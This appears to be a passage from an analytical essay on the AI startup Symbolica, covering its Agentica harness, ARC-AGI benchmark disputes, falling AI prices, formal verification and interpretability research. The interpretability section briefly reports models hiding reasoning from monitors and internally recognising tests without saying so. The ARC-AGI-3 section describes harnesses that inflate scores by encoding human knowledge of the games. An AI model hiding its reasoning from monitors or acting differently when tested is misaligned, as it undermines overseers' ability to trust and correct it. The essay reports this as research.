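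Morgan also held that reliability has to be part of the design. Evidence for this would be a kind of error that transformers make at every size but that a structured model, equally good at the task, cannot make. Supporters of scaling could respond with transformers that rarely make the error, or with a separate checker that catches it. For example, a proof checker such as Lean accepts a valid proof whatever kind of model wrote it. Neither side has such a neat solution for ordinary facts, because a grammatical sentence can still give the wrong date.

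The last disagreement is over whether a formal specification makes a trained model understandable. One could test this by giving two groups of engineers the same trained model, showing the specification to only one group, and asking both to predict the model's mistakes on new inputs. Symbolica's claim would hold up if the group with the specification did clearly better. It would look weaker if both groups did equally well, or if engineers could predict a transformer's mistakes just as accurately by studying it after training. Zhang and colleagues had already predicted most of one transformer's failures this way, though their model had only four layers.

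## What Symbolica did after the round, and how the rival predictions fared

Engineers cannot run any of these comparisons without a structured model, and Symbolica does not appear to have released one. Morgan had promised a coding assistant for early 2025. In April 2026 Symbolica's blog listed five posts, the oldest from December 2025, and all of them concerned Agentica, a set of tools for putting other companies' language models to work. None announced a coding assistant, a structured model or another funding round. The company may have built models that it kept private, or raised money quietly. But if a structured model had beaten a transformer at lower cost, Symbolica would have had every reason to publish the result. (A computer-algebra program also named Symbolica has no connection with the company.)

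### The break with the category theorists

According to Baez, the group of mathematicians Symbolica had recruited was breaking up by February 2025. He wrote that Morgan "was never fully sold on category theory" and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs, the approach the company's research leads had called unviable. After continued disagreements, Morgan fired some of the category theorists and had one of them removed from the office, and another resigned. Baez added that nondisclosure agreements keep them from discussing it publicly.

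This account is one-sided. Baez counts many of the category theorists working in AI as friends, does not say who told him, and includes no response from Morgan or the company. His post also lists Neil Ghani, whom Symbolica had hired, among the people working for Glaive, a Glasgow non-profit that applies category theory to checking AI systems. That fits the story because it suggests Ghani had left Symbolica, but it does not show why.

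If Baez is right, Symbolica may have stopped backing categorical deep learning before anyone could find out whether it worked, which makes the missing model weaker evidence against the idea than it first appears. The missing model is stronger evidence about the investment, because Khosla had judged the idea largely by the people it attracted.

### Agentica

Symbolica released the Agentica SDK, a free software kit for developers, in December 2025. It is a harness, meaning software that gives a language model tools, memory and a way to act. The developer picks a model from a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and Agentica lets that model act by writing and running code.

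Symbolica's *Beyond Code Mode* (2025) illustrates the difference with a question about the month's weather in San Francisco. Under the usual method, a model writes a separate request for each day and has to repeat any result it uses again. A model that can write code needs only a short loop, and the program stores the results. Symbolica credited Cloudflare and Anthropic with already exploring this idea. It added live objects, which the model receives instead of a fixed list of tools. When an agent looks up a user in a database, for example, the result comes with its own operations, such as updating the record or fetching the user's posts, so the agent discovers what it can do as it works.

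Two other features come closer to Symbolica's original research:

- **Typed outputs.** The developer states what type of object the agent must return. Agentica does not let the agent finish until it returns one or reports an error.
- **Sub-agents.** An agent can start other agents and pass each of them only the objects it needs. Asked to summarise every user's spending, it can give each user to a separate agent and collect the answers.

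On its homepage in August 2026, Symbolica described types and composition as building blocks of category theory and said that Agentica drew on both. That description is fair, but most modern programming languages also have types and composition. Agentica's typed outputs, like the well-typed functions in the position paper with DeepMind, can still be wrong. Requiring an agent to return a user record prevents it from returning a paragraph of text, but the record may be for the wrong user.

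Recursion also carried over into Agentica. An agent that hands smaller pieces of a problem to agents like itself follows a recursive procedure, and the code makes each step explicit. Gavranović had argued that transformers struggle to learn such procedures from examples. Agentica avoids this difficulty by using an ordinary program to handle the repetition.

The main change is that Agentica puts the structure around a network that another company has already trained, whereas in 2024 Morgan wanted to build it into a network before training. Symbolica's product therefore runs on the large transformers it was supposed to replace. The intended customers have changed too. The earlier plan was to build auditable models for hospitals and banks, but Symbolica's *Introducing Agentica* (2026) announced a test version for people who do not program, with examples such as an agent that watches San Francisco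 rental listings and one that looks for designer sales in London.

Symbolica had not given up its earlier goal. On its homepage in August 2026, it still described a "symbolic reasoning engine" that would combine symbolic and neural methods within the architecture, and said this needed "several fundamental breakthroughs". Elsewhere on the page, it wrote about such models in the present tense and said they had provable guarantees. The more cautious description is easier to believe because Symbolica had not released such a model.

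### Agentica on ARC-AGI-2

Symbolica's best evidence for Agentica comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. People take about five minutes on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests.

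Symbolica's agent treated each puzzle as a programming problem. It guessed a rule, wrote it as a Python function, ran the function on the example grids and used any mismatches to revise the guess. It could also start up to nine sub-agents to try other rules. Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) gives these scores and costs per puzzle on the 120 public puzzles:

| Model | Alone | With Agentica |
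|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15%, $1.37 | 49.58%, $10.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.81%, $2.05 | 70.27%, $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03%, $3.81 | 85.28%, $6.94 |

The figure for GPT-5.2 alone covers only 107 of the 120 puzzles, and the model scored 53.33% on the full set. The costs of the two Claude runs with Agentica are partly estimates, because Symbolica assumed the provider would charge a reduced rate for 85% of the input.

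Agentica helped all three models, but it helped the better models less. It added 21 points to Opus 4.5's score at nearly eight times the cost, and 6 points to Opus 4.6's at nearly twice the cost. Switching models was the better bargain, since Opus 4.6 on its own scored 29 points more than Opus 4.5 with Agentica, for little more than a third of the price.

Sub-agents may also have contributed less than the ability to run code. Symbolica compared its GPT-5.2 result with the 68.33% scored by another team's harness, which let the model run Python but not create sub-agents. The two results differ by about two puzzles out of 120, which could be luck. The test therefore gives little evidence that sub-agents, Agentica's most distinctive feature, improve results, although they might matter more on longer tasks.

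### The argument over ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and has a few possible actions, but gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. The foundation kept only games that at least two of ten members of the public had fully solved on their first attempt.

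The score depends on how few actions the player needs. For each completed level it is

(human actions ÷ player's actions)²

with a cap for players who are much quicker than people. If people typically need 10 actions and an AI system needs 20, the system gets 25% for the level. If it needs 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

On launch day, Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported an "unverified" 36.08% on the 25 public games, using Opus 4.6 with Agentica, for $1,005. The same model without Agentica had scored 0.25% for $8,900, though at a higher reasoning setting. Agentica passed 113 of the 182 levels, or 62%, but its score was much lower because it was often inefficient. In one game it spent 3,962 actions on a single level and got almost no credit for it.

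A harness can raise a model's score by helping it keep track of what it has learned or by giving it a person's knowledge of the test. Critics who read Symbolica's published prompts argued that someone had worked out how the games behave and written it down for the model. Symbolica maintained that the harness was not specific to ARC-AGI.

The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, kept all such results off its official leaderboard. Its *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that the test should measure a model's intelligence, not that of the people who prepared it. To show that a public score can mean little, the foundation released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. It also tested a harness from Duke University, whose designers had seen only three of the games. That harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of the game TR87, but left it at 0% on another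 game, BP35.

Symbolica's own results show a similar split. Its agent scored above 65% on eight games, including 69% on TR87, and below 9% on another eight, including 0.2% on BP35. A general method for learning unfamiliar games would probably score more evenly, so this favours the critics.

Symbolica's harness also shows no sign of having been fitted to the three games that were public when the company had early access to the benchmark. It had solved those games, which were apparently the ones the Duke team used, but on launch day it averaged 34% on them, slightly below its average for all 25. Its prompts could still have contained advice that suits games of this kind. Running the harness unchanged on the private games, or on a quite different task, would separate the two explanations.

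### GPT-6 Astra on the private games

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later came close to a perfect score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two main results on the semi-private set, 55 games that the foundation does not publish:

- With the Standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to carry forward, Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000.
- With the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000.

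These figures do not show that Agentica is a worse harness, because Symbolica used an older model, reported its own score and played different games. A fair comparison would run both harnesses with the same model on the same private games. The difference in difficulty does not explain Astra's lead, however, because the foundation made the private games harder than the public ones. Agentica cost less, at about $40 a game compared with about $340 for Astra with the Provider Adapter. The foundation paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

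Astra's notes bear more directly on Morgan's argument. While playing, it invented a shorthand for each game's objects, rules and plans. One plan, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", listed in order the changes to make to two coloured mechanisms. In a separate trial with a harness that let it run code, Astra wrote its own maze solver and checked its predictions against what happened in the game. Morgan had expected to supply this kind of structure through a network's design, but Astra produced it for games it had not seen, without a designer who knew their rules.

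This is the strongest evidence against Symbolica's original plan, but it has limits. ARC Prize observed the notation but did not test how much it contributed to the score. The games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much real work. OpenAI may also have trained Astra on similar games. ARC Prize believes AI companies did something like this with its earlier puzzles, deliberately or not, and made the private games unlike the public ones partly for that reason. Model size alone did not produce the result either, since ARC Prize attributes recent models' progress largely to methods that let them reason at length before answering.

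The gap between 62.7% and 99.9% also shows that Symbolica was right that harnesses matter. But the better harness came from features that OpenAI had built for its own model. The foundation had predicted in March that model developers would absorb the best general ideas from outside harnesses. That would be a problem for Symbolica, because its only released product is a harness.

### Cost

Morgan claimed that structured models would be cheaper, but the price of ordinary ones was falling rapidly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess fell 13-fold a year. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) put the same decline at about 47% a quarter since 2023.

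At that rate, a structured model that started at a tenth of a transformer's price would lose its advantage in about 11 months if its own price stayed the same. Between Symbolica's announcement in April 2024 and September 2026, the price of reaching a fixed score would have fallen more than 500-fold. Cheaper chips would also lower the structured model's price, but this would offset only part of the decline, because AI prices fell much faster than the price of computing power.

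Some cases were more extreme. Roodman and Bye estimated that in January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna could match that score for 0.04 cents a question.

Built-in structure may still produce savings, and a developer could add one like the equivariant transformer's to those already driving prices down. But with prices falling, a startup could not rely on a fixed saving for long. Prices fell for results that AI systems could already achieve, while the best results remained expensive, as the bills for Astra's games show.

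### Reliability

The large laboratories made progress on reliability by checking a model's work instead of redesigning the model. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude wrote formal proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Unlike a test, which covers only the inputs somebody tries, a formal proof covers every case within its terms. One group of proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and in some cases fixed them before proving the code safe.

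Such proofs used to take years of expert work. A proof checker catches Claude's mistakes, so making many of them doesn't make the final result less certain. The exact rules that had drawn Symbolica to code and theorem proving also helped a transformer.

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, described how an Anthropic engineer had used Claude to turn a program into formal mathematics and fix a series of real bugs. They welcomed this, but argued that a checked proof covers only its own model of the program and its own specification. As proofs become easier to produce, they wrote, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, which sells this kind of expertise, but their point holds regardless. For example, a proof that a payment program never crashes does not show that it pays the right person.

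This leaves some room for Symbolica's original idea. Somebody still has to describe a task's structure precisely, and category theory and type theory are good tools for that. But the description can go into a checker that works with any model, so nobody has to build it into a network.

### Interpretability

Transformers remained hard to understand, much as Morgan had said. Anthropic's interpretability team had spent years trying to explain neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety within 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and the company needed to investigate misbehaviour in its current models. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic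 Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

Models' written reasoning is also becoming less informative. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He also reported that OpenAI had found Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra's shorthand is therefore not a full record of how it played. Its best score came with the Provider Adapter, which preserves reasoning that outsiders cannot see.

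Researchers have made more progress in translating a model's internal activity into words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, describes a method that trains two copies of a language model together. One turns a list of the model's internal numbers into a description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. The closer the match, the more information the description must contain. Before Anthropic released Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model internally represented the situation as a test but did not say so. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful description, the text can still mislead. Anthropic uses tools of this kind to monitor its models, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the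 main defence.

Some evidence also supports Morgan's view that a network's design affects how well people can understand it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata examined the last layer of an image-recognition network, where the neurons had seemed almost impossible to interpret. He found that with later improvements to the architecture, and no change in size or training data, at least 99% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. Engineers had made those improvements to help deep networks learn, without using category theory or trying to make the networks clearer. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls his broader argument a working hypothesis. Knowing what each neuron responds to is also still far from predicting what the whole network will do.
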